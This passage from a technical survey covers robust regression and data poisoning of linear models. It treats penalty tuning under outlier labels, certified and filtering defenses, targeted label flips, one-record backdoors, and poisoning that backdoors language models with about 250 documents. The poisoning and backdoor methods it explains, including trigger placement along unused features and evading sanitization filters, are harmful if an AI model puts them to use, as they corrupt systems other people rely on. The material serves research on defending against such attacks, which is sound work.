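| Das and colleagues, single-index model | Distance from w* | σ√ε | Length of w* fixed at 1 |

None of these results bounds the classification error directly. For logistic regression, trimmed maximum likelihood's excess loss of 0.0003 implies, by the square-root inequality, an excess classification error of at most about 0.023. That is roughly twice Kearns and Li's lower bound of 0.0101, although their bound comes from a distribution that puts 1% of its probability on a single input, which a Gaussian distribution cannot do.

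## Can tuning the penalty restore clean performance?

Practitioners who suspect bad labels usually try several penalties and keep the one that predicts best on a validation set (records held back from training). An exact formula for the error can show how well this works, whereas the bounds so far describe the worst case or leave constants unspecified. In the model below, no positive penalty removes the effect of the bad labels in large samples if they follow a flatter slope than the good ones. If the validation set contains the same bad labels, tuning the penalty on it can make predictions on clean data worse.

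### A model with an exact answer

In *Asymptotic Characterisation of Robust Empirical Risk Minimisation Performance*, Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues (2023) study Gaussian inputs with uncorrelated features of equal variance, taken here as one. Each label is an outlier with probability ε. An outlier equals βw*·x plus noise of variance τ², and any other label equals w*·x plus noise of variance σ². Outliers do not depend on the true rule w* when β = 0, and they differ from the other labels only in their noise when β = 1.

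They fit this data with a ridge penalty centred at zero and one of three losses: squared, absolute or Huber. As the number of examples n and the number of features d grow with n/d fixed, the error converges to a single number that depends only on ε, β, σ, τ, n/d, λ and the Huber threshold γ. This number has an explicit formula for the squared loss, but finding it for the other two requires solving six equations numerically.

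An upper bound of order σ²ε² is not enough to determine which of two losses does better on given data, or which λ is best. The exact formula determines both, but only for data of this kind.

The model describes a plausible mistake at the housing office, such as entering last year's lettings as 30% of this year's records. After the office subtracts last year's predictions w0·x from every rent, the genuine records follow a weight vector of length D and the stale ones follow the zero vector. This is the model with β = 0, and its penalty towards zero is the centred ridge penalty.

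### Why the fit comes out too short

With uncorrelated features of variance one, least squares in large samples returns the average of yx, which is

(1 − ε)w* + εβw* = (1 − ε + εβ)w*.

Its excess risk on clean data is therefore

‖(1 − ε + εβ)w* − w*‖² = ε²(1 − β)²‖w*‖².

For ε = 0.3 and β = 0, the fit is 0.7w* and the excess risk is 0.09‖w*‖². In the one-feature rent example, with w0 = 1 and w* = 2, the stale records lower the slope to 1.7. More data does not reduce this excess-risk floor, and neither noise variance affects it.

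A ridge penalty divides the large-sample fit by 1 + λ. If β is below 1, the fit is already too short, so every positive λ increases the error. At λ = 0.1 the fit shrinks from 0.7w* to 0.64w*, and the excess risk rises from 0.09‖w*‖² to 0.13‖w*‖². Restoring the correct length would require λ = −0.3. If β is above 1, the fit is too long, and λ = ε(β − 1) corrects it exactly.

The penalty does harm here because it shifts the fitted slope in the same direction as the stale records do. A penalty of λ = 0.3 centred on a slope of 3 would bring the fitted slope from 1.7 to exactly 2, but the office cannot know that.

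In smaller samples, a penalty also reduces ordinary sampling error, which can outweigh the shortening. With σ² = 1, τ² = 5, D = 1 and the same outliers, the exact formula shows that a positive penalty helps on clean data only when there are fewer than about 13 examples per feature. The rent model, with 100 features and 10,000 lettings, has 100 examples per feature.

### How much a robust loss helps

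The Huber loss also gives a multiple of w* in large samples. Let p be the share of genuine labels within γ of the fit and p′ the same share for outliers. Without a penalty, the equations of Vilucchio and colleagues reduce to

fit = w* · ((1 − ε)p + εβp′)/((1 − ε)p + εp′).

Outliers therefore get less weight than genuine labels only if they are more widely scattered around the fit. The table gives the large-sample excess risk on clean data without a penalty, for ε = 0.3, β = 0, σ² = 1 and D = 1.

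| Loss | τ² = 0.5 | τ² = 5 | τ² = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Huber, γ = 1 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.0023 |
| Absolute | 0.098 | 0.024 | 0.0017 |

The robust losses help a great deal against noisy outliers and do slight harm when the outliers are less noisy than the genuine labels. They also limit the effect of distance. The floor for the squared loss grows as D², but for the absolute loss with τ² = 5 it levels off at about 0.23 as D grows. This agrees with Chinot's result that false labels add an error set by the noise level.

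The data contain enough information to avoid all of these floors. The Bayes-optimal estimate uses the model's exact probabilities, and its clean error falls to zero in proportion to d/n.

### Clean and polluted validation data

Theorem V.1 of Vilucchio and colleagues shows that, as n/d grows, the angle between the fitted and true weights shrinks to zero for all three losses, whatever the values of λ and γ. In the limit, the fitted weights can therefore differ from the true weights only in length.

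The best length for the learned weight vector depends on the test data. For clean data, it is the length of w*. For fresh data with the same share of outliers as the training data, the best linear prediction is (1 − ε + εβ)w*·x, because that is the average label at x. The paper's "generalisation error" refers to this corrupted case, and its "estimation error" is the clean excess risk.

On the polluted target, the squared loss reaches the best possible error if λ shrinks in proportion to d/n, and so does the Huber loss with a tuned threshold. With the best λ ≥ 0, the absolute loss and the Huber loss with a fixed threshold reach it, for β between 0 and 1, exactly when

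τ² − σ² ≥ (1 − β)²(2ε − 1).

For β above 1, the inequality reverses. On the clean target, no loss with λ ≥ 0 succeeds when β is below 1, but all three losses can when β is above 1. At β = 1, the outliers cause no shortening. When a method succeeds, its remaining error falls as d/n.

For β below 1, the inequality means that outliers scatter around the polluted target at least as widely as genuine labels do. In the example, it requires τ² ≥ 0.6. Above that value, the unpenalised Huber fit is longer than 0.7w*, and a positive penalty can shorten it to match the polluted target.

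That correction makes the fit worse on clean data. With τ² = 5 and γ = 1, the unpenalised Huber fit is 0.83w*. In large samples, tuning on polluted data selects λ ≈ 0.10, which shortens the fit to 0.70w* and raises the clean excess risk from 0.029 to 0.09. This increase would cancel the office's entire gain from using the Huber loss.

The next table shows the same conflict for the squared loss with 10,000 lettings, 100 features and τ² = 5. Each excess risk is relative to the best linear prediction for that kind of data.

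| Squared-loss fit | Multiple of w* | Excess risk, polluted data | Excess risk, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.70 | 0.024 | 0.114 |
| λ = 0.049, the best on polluted data | 0.67 | 0.023 | 0.133 |
| No penalty, then divided by 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.140 | 0.050 |

The last row shows the fix that Vilucchio and colleagues propose, which keeps the direction of the fit and corrects its length. This requires either the true length or a validation set without outliers. Using clean data only to choose λ is not enough here, because the best non-negative value is λ = 0, and even then the fit is too short.

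A small clean set is enough because it is used to estimate only one number. With 100 verified lettings, regressing the rents on the model's predictions adds about 0.01 to the excess risk, whereas 100 lettings would be far too few to fit 100 weights from scratch. The office can also correct the model before training by multiplying the labels and the Huber threshold by the same factor and adjusting λ accordingly.

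### A few outliers, and when the Huber loss gains nothing

For small ε, Vilucchio and colleagues give the best penalty for the squared loss on polluted data. For the average loss and D = 1, it is approximately

λ = (d/n) · (σ² + ε((1 − β)² + τ² + (1 − 2β)σ²)).

At ε = 0 this is the clean-data optimum from the first section. Outliers with β = 0 increase it by adding noise and shortening the target. With 1% outliers, τ² = 5 and 100 lettings per feature, the best λ rises from 0.0100 to 0.0107. The λ that minimises the clean excess risk falls below 0.001, because the outliers already provide almost all the useful shrinkage. Using 0.0107 instead adds only about 0.0001 to the clean excess risk at this level of corruption.

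The Huber loss does not always improve on the squared loss. With ten examples per feature, 30% outliers, β = 0 and σ² = 1, the best γ on polluted data becomes infinite when the outliers are less noisy than the genuine labels, which makes the Huber loss the same as the squared loss. The difference between the two losses is substantial only when the outliers are very noisy and ε is intermediate. When outliers are rare and very noisy, collecting more data reduces the advantage of the Huber loss.

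Those comparisons use the polluted target, which training with the squared loss reaches anyway in large samples. The advantage against noisy outliers persists on clean data, as the table of floors shows.

Vilucchio and colleagues also tested non-Gaussian inputs, using random features computed from MNIST digits. They generated the labels from their outlier model and tuned the penalty to minimise error on clean data. The error still levelled off above zero for all three losses, and the Huber loss still gave the same error as the squared loss when the outliers had little noise.

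### Negative penalties and losses that flatten out

A negative penalty pushes the weights away from the starting point and can undo the shortening. With the squared loss, the training problem stays convex as long as λ is above −(1 − √(d/n))². At 100 examples per feature, this limit is −0.81, so the problem is still convex at the required λ of −0.3.

In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) reach a similar conclusion without assuming outliers. They let the weights that generate the training labels differ from those that generate the test labels. If the training weights are a scaled-down copy of the test weights, the best λ is negative when the features are uncorrelated, there are more examples than features, and noise is low. But choosing a negative λ still requires clean data, since corrupted data favours a positive one.

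The Huber and absolute losses grow only linearly, so any negative penalty eventually outweighs them and the objective falls without limit as the weights grow. Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025) find in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* that a useful local minimum still exists if the penalty is only slightly negative. In their experiments with the Huber loss, gradient descent reached this minimum when the initial weights had a small norm and diverged when the norm was large.

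The same paper proves exact formulas for some non-convex losses, including Tukey's loss, which is nearly flat for large misses. With tuned settings, Tukey's loss had a lower clean error than the Huber loss on data with random outliers. In a large-sample calculation for the running example, with τ² = 5, shrinking the threshold of such a loss lowers the floor towards 0.0008, compared with 0.024 for the absolute loss. But a very small threshold uses few of the records, so it needs a large sample.

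Flat losses can have misleading local minima, as the section on corrupted inputs explained. Hammouda and Ndaoud (2024), in *Robust Regression under Adversarial Contamination*, address this problem for the Welsch loss, which also flattens out. Their algorithm provably reaches a region where the objective is convex. Its estimate avoids the bias that large outliers cause in convex methods whenever this is possible with the given data, even if the adversary knows all the data.

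### Heavy-tailed data

The floor comes from outlying labels whose errors depend on the inputs. For example, at β = 0 the error in an outlying label includes −w*·x. As with oblivious false labels, large errors cause no floor if they average to zero and are independent of the inputs.

In *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data*, Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues (2024) find that if the label noise and the inputs both have finite variance, the squared error in the weights falls to zero at the rate d/n for both the squared and the Huber loss. If the noise has infinite variance, the average error is infinite with the squared loss but still falls at the rate d/n with the tuned Huber loss.

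In this setting, a positive penalty helps because it reduces sampling error. When data were limited, the Huber loss with a small fixed penalty had an error above the Bayes-optimal level, even with the best threshold. Tuning the penalty as well lowered the error to that level or very close to it.

Heavy-tailed inputs can even speed up learning when the labels are genuine, because rare, huge inputs determine the weights very precisely, much as the extreme flats did when the floor areas were correct. If the density of the input scale s falls as s^(−2a−1) with a below 1, the inputs have infinite variance and the squared error in the weights falls as (d/n)^(1/a), or (d/n)² at a = 1/2.

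Adomaityte and colleagues derive their formulas with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but the formulas agree well with simulations that use 1,000 features. When they used ten years of daily returns on 858 New York stocks as inputs, with artificial labels, a formula that allowed for heavy tails predicted the error better than a Gaussian one.

The starting point matters again when the squared loss is used and the noise has infinite variance. *The Conjugate Domain Dichotomy* (Agiropoulos, 2026) considers a penalty centred at w0 that grows with the noise. This penalty stops the error from diverging, but only by returning the fit to w0, so the excess risk is again D². In simulations with an accurate w0, this method did far better than a Huber fit with a penalty centred at zero. Only the squared-loss fit used the accurate w0, so the comparison is not evidence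 against the Huber loss.

Heavy tails can also change how the damage grows with ε. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study an exactly solvable form of ridge regression that truncates extreme values. They find that the damage grows as one power of ε when d/n stays fixed and as another when data are plentiful.

### When the direction is wrong as well

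Rescaling the fitted weights can restore clean performance only if they point in the same direction as w*. In the 2023 model they do, because the outliers follow a multiple of w*. If the outliers instead follow a different vector v, least squares converges to (1 − ε)w* + εv. Suppose 30% of the labels follow a v that has the same length as w* and is orthogonal to it. The excess risk is then 0.18‖w*‖², and the best rescaling reduces it only to 0.155‖w*‖².

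The Huber fit can also point in the wrong direction when there is no outlying slope. In *Precise Asymptotics for Dense High-Dimensional Huber Regression under Heteroscedasticity*, Zhou, Venkataramanan and Zou (2026) let the size of the noise depend on the inputs through a second weight vector. If the noise is asymmetric, the Huber fit can shift along that vector, whereas least squares stays centred on the truth. In their simulation, 10% of the errors were large and positive before centring, and the Huber fit gave a clearly nonzero weight to a feature that strongly affected the noise but had a true weight of zero.

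The biggest limitation of the exact formulas is that they assume random outliers. The model does cover an attacker who chooses β. With D = σ = 1, setting β = −100 for 1% of the labels gives an excess risk of about 1 with the squared loss, but only about 0.00014 with the Huber loss with γ = 1. The second figure matches the earlier one for false rents on flats picked at random. The model does not cover the more harmful attack on the most extreme flats.

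*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) analyses an attack that adds a fixed pattern to some of the inputs and changes their labels. The fitted weights then align with the pattern, and changing the length of the weight vector cannot correct this error in its direction.

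## How much damage do real attacks do, and what does a small excess risk miss?

In tests on real data, the same share of planted records has raised a linear classifier's error by anything from 2 to 33 percentage points. These figures are averages over clean inputs. A model can have almost no excess error on clean inputs and still give an attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular pattern.

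### Filtering before training

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* assumes a defender who discards every record outside a permitted region and trains a support vector machine, a linear classifier with the hinge loss, on the rest. The attacker knows the defence and all the clean data, and can add records but not alter the clean ones. Let a be the number of planted records per clean record. This is slightly larger than ε, the planted fraction of the whole training set. For example, when a = 30%, ε is 23%.

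For any weights w that the training could have chosen,

clean loss of the poisoned model ≤ C(w) + a × (largest loss of w on any permitted record),

where C(w) is again the average loss on the clean sample. The losses on planted records cannot be negative, so the poisoned model's clean loss is at most its combined loss on all the records. Training minimised that combined loss, so w cannot have a smaller one.

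Someone with clean data can minimise the right-hand side over w, which is a convex problem. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every mistake, so the result also limits the classification error. It carries over to fresh data if training and test losses are close and the filter removes few important genuine records.

The filter in the experiments removes records that lie too far from the centre of their class. When it used the true centres, it worked well on two image tasks: telling ones from sevens in MNIST and dogs from fish in Dogfish. No attack tested pushed the error above 4%, even at a = 30%, and the certified limits were 7% and 10%. But on IMDB reviews, planting just 3% corrupted records raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have 89,527 word features, most of them irrelevant, so an attacker has a lot of room within the region the filter permits.

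A real defender has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, so planted records can shift the centres and the permitted region with them. At a = 30%, this raised the error from 1% to 40% on MNIST and to 22% on Dogfish. Both data sets still had useful certificates up to a = 5%. The 7% limit at a = 30% therefore applies only to a filter that requires clean data to build.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) extended the warning to outlier filters more generally. It also contains a short argument that the weakness comes from convex losses. The best rule makes at most one extra mistake per planted record, so a rule with the fewest mistakes on the enlarged training set has a clean training error that exceeds the best possible by at most a, or 3 percentage points for 3% planted records. Convex losses allow more damage because one planted record with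 a very large loss can outweigh many mistakes on genuine records. But minimising the number of mistakes directly is computationally intractable in general.

Later defences, such as Sever, use each record's effect on the fit instead of its distance from a centre. For regression, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) proposed a trimmed loss in *Manipulating Machine Learning*. Their method fits the model, keeps the records with the smallest errors, refits, and repeats until the selection stops changing. It worked well against their attacks on health-care, loan and house-price data. Trimming can still keep the wrong records, because a false record with an extreme input may fit better than the genuine ones. The later method of Awasthi and colleagues adds a separate filter for such inputs.

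### Why some data sets resist attack

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the strongest attacks then known against support vector machines with no defence. The table gives the worst result on each data set with 3% planted records. Adult consists of census records, and Filtered Enron leaves out the 3% of emails nearest the boundary between spam and other mail.

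| Data | Clean error | Rise in error (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / region size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

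The last two columns use the scores w·x of the clean model. Separation is the gap between the average scores of the two classes, and spread is the standard deviation within a class. Region size is the difference between the highest and lowest scores possible for permitted inputs. Suya and colleagues computed separation and spread on test examples that the clean model classifies correctly.

An attack that moves the boundary does little harm if the classes are separated well enough that few examples lie near it. Suppose the scores in each class are Gaussian with standard deviation one, and an attack moves the boundary by one. The error rises from 0.1% to 1.1% if the class averages are six apart, and from 16% to 26% if they are two apart.

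How much a planted record can change the model depends on the size of the region where the attacker may place it. Suya and colleagues derive the optimal attack exactly for a one-feature Gaussian model whose weight is restricted to +1 or −1. If the region is small, the attacker can only move the decision boundary. If it is large enough, the attacker can reverse the sign of the weight, and the model then misclassifies nearly every point it used to classify correctly.

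For general data they use the inequality behind the certificates, with the clean model's own weights as w. For the hinge loss it becomes

poisoned error ≤ clean hinge loss + a(1 + region size).

This is closely related to the earlier bounds of order εGD. With no intercept and w0 = 0, G is the length of the longest permitted input and D is the length of the clean weights, so the region size is at most 2GD. The region size can be much smaller, because it depends only on the part of each input that lies along the clean weights. The margin y(w·x) enters through the clean hinge loss, which is zero only if every example has a margin of at least 1. That requires the average values of w·x for the two classes to be at least 2 apart.

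The inequality explains the ranking of the data sets better than it explains the amount of damage. With a gap of exactly 2, the ratios in the table give region sizes of about 9 for ones and sevens and 200 for Enron. At a = 3%, the second term of the bound is then 0.29 for ones and sevens, far above the measured error of 3.6%, and 6.0 for Enron, which sets no limit because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The Gaussian model is also only a rough guide, since Gaussian classes with Enron's separation ratio of 1.18 would have a clean error of about 28%, ten times the real one.

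Clean error predicts vulnerability poorly. Adult has by far the highest clean error and is among the hardest to attack, while removing the difficult emails from Enron left it just as vulnerable. Suya and colleagues also applied the class-centre filter to Enron, which raised the ratio of separation to region size from 0.01 to 0.11. The attack still increased the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without the filter. They describe the link between these properties and robustness as a correlation. The measured errors are lower limits on the possible damage, because a better attack may exist.

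### How many labels protect a single prediction?

An attacker may target one decision, such as a particular loan application, and leave the average error almost unchanged. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu S and colleagues, 2025) measures how exposed a single prediction is to such an attack. Its measure is the smallest number of training labels that would have to change for some linear classifier to fit the altered training set perfectly and also give the attacker's chosen answer on the target.

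Computing this number is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and most researchers doubt that one exists. The proof uses vertex cover, the standard NP-complete problem of finding the fewest points in a network that touch every link. Each point gets its own feature and a record with label −1. Each link gets a record that has label +1 and contains the features of its two endpoints plus one feature shared by all links. The target contains only the shared feature, and the attacker wants the answer −1.

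If neither endpoint's label changes, all three weights in the link's record are negative and the classifier gets that link wrong. For every link, the attacker must therefore change the label of an endpoint or of the link itself. Changing the link's own label never reduces the number of changes needed, so finding the fewest changes solves the vertex cover problem.

This reasoning requires an intercept of zero. With weights of 9 and an intercept of −10, the classifier fits all the original labels and gives the answer the attacker wants, so the attacker would not need to change anything. Adding enough records with all features zero and label +1 fixes the argument, because a classifier that fits them cannot have a negative intercept.

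The result concerns the exact count, but good limits on it can often be found. Gupta and colleagues find a lower limit by splitting the data into small parts, computing the exact count for each part and adding up these counts. A classifier that works for the whole data set also works for each part, so the sum can't exceed the true count. They find an upper limit by training a classifier that gives the wanted answer and counting the labels it contradicts. On 15 public data sets, the average count was as low as 3% of the labels. For one handwritten zero, changing two labels out of thousands was enough to allow the answer "four".

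The count describes what is possible with the data, and a particular training method may behave differently. The method might choose another classifier that also fits the changed labels, or it might produce the attacker's answer after fewer changes, because ordinary training does not have to fit every label.

Another kind of certificate requires a change to the training. Suppose the office divides its records into 100 groups according to their inputs, trains a classifier on each group and takes a majority vote. Changing one label affects at most one vote, so if 80 of the 100 classifiers output yes, no set of 29 changed labels can reverse the answer. However, each classifier is trained on only a hundredth of the data. With 10,000 lettings and 100 features, each would have just one example per feature.

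### Accurate on clean inputs, wrong on triggered ones

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Suppose the rent records have a field for a building code that no genuine letting uses, so its value is always zero. The weight on this field doesn't affect any genuine prediction. If the weight is 10, entering a 1 in the field raises the predicted rent by 1,000 euros, yet the model's excess risk is zero.

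The same can happen if clean inputs vary only slightly along a direction. Suppose a feature has mean zero and variance s², is uncorrelated with the others, and has a weight that is wrong by c. The wrong weight adds c²s² to the excess risk, but increasing the feature by t changes the prediction error by ct. With c = 10 and t = 1, that change is 10 whatever the value of s. The excess risk is 100 at s = 1 and only 0.01 at s = 0.01, which is no more than ordinary sampling error adds in the 100-feature rent model.

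Average risk does limit the harm when every direction has a reasonable variance. If inputs have mean zero and their largest variance is one, a trigger of length t changes the prediction error by at most

t√(κ × excess risk).

With an excess risk of 0.01 and t = 1, this is 0.1 at κ = 1 but 10 at κ = 10,000. The condition number κ, which made robust fitting harder earlier, also determines how large an error can be when the average is good.

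In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that a single planted record can be enough to create a backdoor in a linear model. The attacker needs only general facts, such as the range of the inputs, the number of records and the training method, and doesn't have to see any training record. If the planted record lies along a direction in which clean inputs have no component, the poisoned and clean models make exactly the same predictions on clean inputs.

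The proof splits the weights into a part along the unused direction, which alone determines the prediction for the planted record, and a part at right angles to it, which alone determines predictions on clean data. The ridge penalty also splits, because the squared length of the weights is the sum of the parts' squared lengths. Training therefore solves two separate problems, and the one for clean data is the same as without the planted record.

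If clean inputs use the direction, the theory gives less assurance about performance on clean data. Peinemann and colleagues show that the clean risk is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times the risk on a mixture in which one example in n is poisoned. At n = 10,000 the factor is 1.0001. But the bound is useful only if the trained model has low risk on the mixture, and a linear model may be unable to fit the clean and poisoned examples together, as happened with the Huber loss and the single false flat.

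In experiments on seven data sets, with 1,000 to 50,000 training examples, a single planted record gave the attacker full control of predictions on triggered inputs. Performance on clean inputs fell modestly in some cases and barely changed in the others. When the experiment added a feature that was zero in every genuine record, the clean and poisoned linear models' predictions matched to two decimal places on all 100 test inputs compared.

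The experiments did not test whether a filter would detect the planted record or the trigger. On some data sets, both were much larger than any genuine input, so a simple range check would catch them, but on a spam data set their lengths were within the normal range.

If a feature is zero in every clean record, clean data don't affect its weight. A ridge penalty centred at zero returns that weight to zero, but a penalty centred at the starting point w0 leaves it at its value in w0, as does gradient descent from w0. If last year's rent model contained a backdoor on the unused building code, retraining from it on clean records would preserve the backdoor. The distance D would not reveal this, because weights with the backdoor can be among the best on clean data, in which case D is zero.

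### A stronger penalty may not help

*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* shows why a ridge penalty may fail as a defence against a trigger, even though it reduces the trigger's weight. In the paper's setup, the inputs are Gaussian with variance one in every direction and the labels are +1 or −1 at random, so the clean data contain nothing to learn. The attacker adds a trigger to a share of the −1 records and changes their labels to +1. As n and d grow together, random-matrix theory gives the distribution of the trained model's output on a new input with the trigger.

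Increasing λ always lowers the average output on triggered inputs in this model. But the attack succeeds whenever the output is positive, so its success rate depends on how large the average is relative to the random variation around it. The following results come from a direct calculation with 77 examples per feature, 1% poisoned records and a trigger of length 5.

| Penalty | Average output on triggered inputs | Standard deviation | Share with the attacker's answer |
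|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 95.0% |
| λ = 1 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 96.5% |

The poisoned records raise the variance of the inputs along the trigger, and ridge regression shrinks high-variance directions proportionally less than others. The penalty therefore suppresses the random weights more than the backdoor. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* finds the same tendency at settings typical of MNIST and in experiments on CIFAR-10, although attack success does not always rise with the penalty strength λ.

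*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) studies a different penalty for kernel regression, the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient measures how much a small change in the input would change the loss. The penalty provably weakens backdoors but also makes the model worse at fitting genuine patterns.

Linear models are easy to inspect because the gradient of a prediction with respect to the input is the weight vector. A large weight on a feature that rarely appears in genuine records is therefore suspicious. For non-linear kernels, *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* finds a range of attacks that work without visibly changing the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input.

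### When a stronger trigger backfires

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) extends the high-dimensional theory to data whose features help predict the label. The two classes are Gaussian with different means and a shared covariance. The attacker again adds a trigger to some of the −1 records and relabels them +1. The trigger can be any length in the training data, but its length is fixed at test time, much as a sticker on a road sign can only be so large.

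For the squared loss, the fitted weights provably align most strongly with the trigger when it lies along the direction in which the inputs vary least. The unused building code is a more extreme case of the same geometry. The proof assumes that the trigger is almost unrelated to the difference between the class means. For the logistic loss, the evidence is numerical.

Lengthening the training trigger helps the attacker only up to a point. A model can fit a record with a very long trigger by putting a very small weight on the trigger, and that weight has little effect when the test trigger is short. Flynn and colleagues prove that the model's alignment with the trigger peaks at a finite training-trigger length for the squared loss and for a class of convex losses that includes the logistic loss.

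Clean accuracy rises with the length of the training trigger. If the trigger is short, the poisoned records look like ordinary mislabelled ones and shrink the weights on the genuine features. A longer trigger lets the model fit those records by putting weight on the trigger instead, so the genuine weights move back towards their values without poisoning.

With unlimited data, this recovery would hardly affect accuracy, because shrinking all the genuine weights by the same factor does not change the sign of any prediction. In a finite sample, the weights also contain random errors, and the variance these add to the scores grows with d/n. The errors do not shrink with the signal, so a weaker signal leads to more mistakes. For CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and cars, with about three training examples per feature, random errors accounted for 20% of the variance of the scores and the trigger for less than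 0.5%.

Logistic regression on these images showed the predicted rise in clean accuracy and the peak in the attack's success. An 18-layer neural network with 5% poisoned records showed both too, although the theory does not cover this network. Anyone who monitors only clean accuracy could therefore see it improve as the planted records become more extreme.

### A fixed number of records or a fixed fraction?

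In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poisoned fraction needed therefore fell as the data grew, which seems at first to conflict with bounds in which the harm is proportional to ε.

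Those bounds limit the average loss on clean inputs, but a backdoor acts on inputs with a trigger. For a linear model with G = D = 1, 250 false records in a million add at most 0.001 to the excess risk under the bound 4εGD, which is less than the sampling term of 0.002. The model could still fail on every triggered input without violating the bound, because the clean average excludes those inputs.

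A one-feature calculation shows when the number of planted records matters and when the fraction does. Suppose n clean records have variance s² in the trigger feature and labels unrelated to it. Another k records have the value 1 in that feature and the label 1. For least squares with a total penalty of Λ/2 times the squared weight, the fitted weight is

k/(ns² + k + Λ).

If s = 0, the weight does not depend on the number of clean records. With k = 100 and Λ = 1, it is 0.99 whether there are 10,000 clean records or a million. With the same k and Λ but s = 1, the weight falls from 0.0099 with 10,000 clean records to 0.0001 with a million. The attacker then needs a fixed fraction of the data to keep the weight at a given level.

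The number of planted records needed to give an unused feature a given weight also depends on the penalty Λ, which equals λ times the number of records, n. Under the usual rule of shrinking λ as 1/√n, both Λ and the number of planted records needed grow as √n, although the planted share of the data still tends to zero. Language models are not linear, and this calculation does not establish that the same mechanism explains the result of Souly and colleagues.

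Suya and colleagues discuss a conjecture that connects the two kinds of result more generally. Under this conjecture, a learner can tolerate about N/m poisoned records when an attack targets one known input, where N is the size of the data set and m is the number of clean examples the most efficient learner needs to get that input right. For an ordinary input, m is fixed, so the tolerable number grows in proportion to N. If clean data contain almost no information about an input with a trigger, m can be as large as N, and the tolerable number stays near one however much clean data there is.
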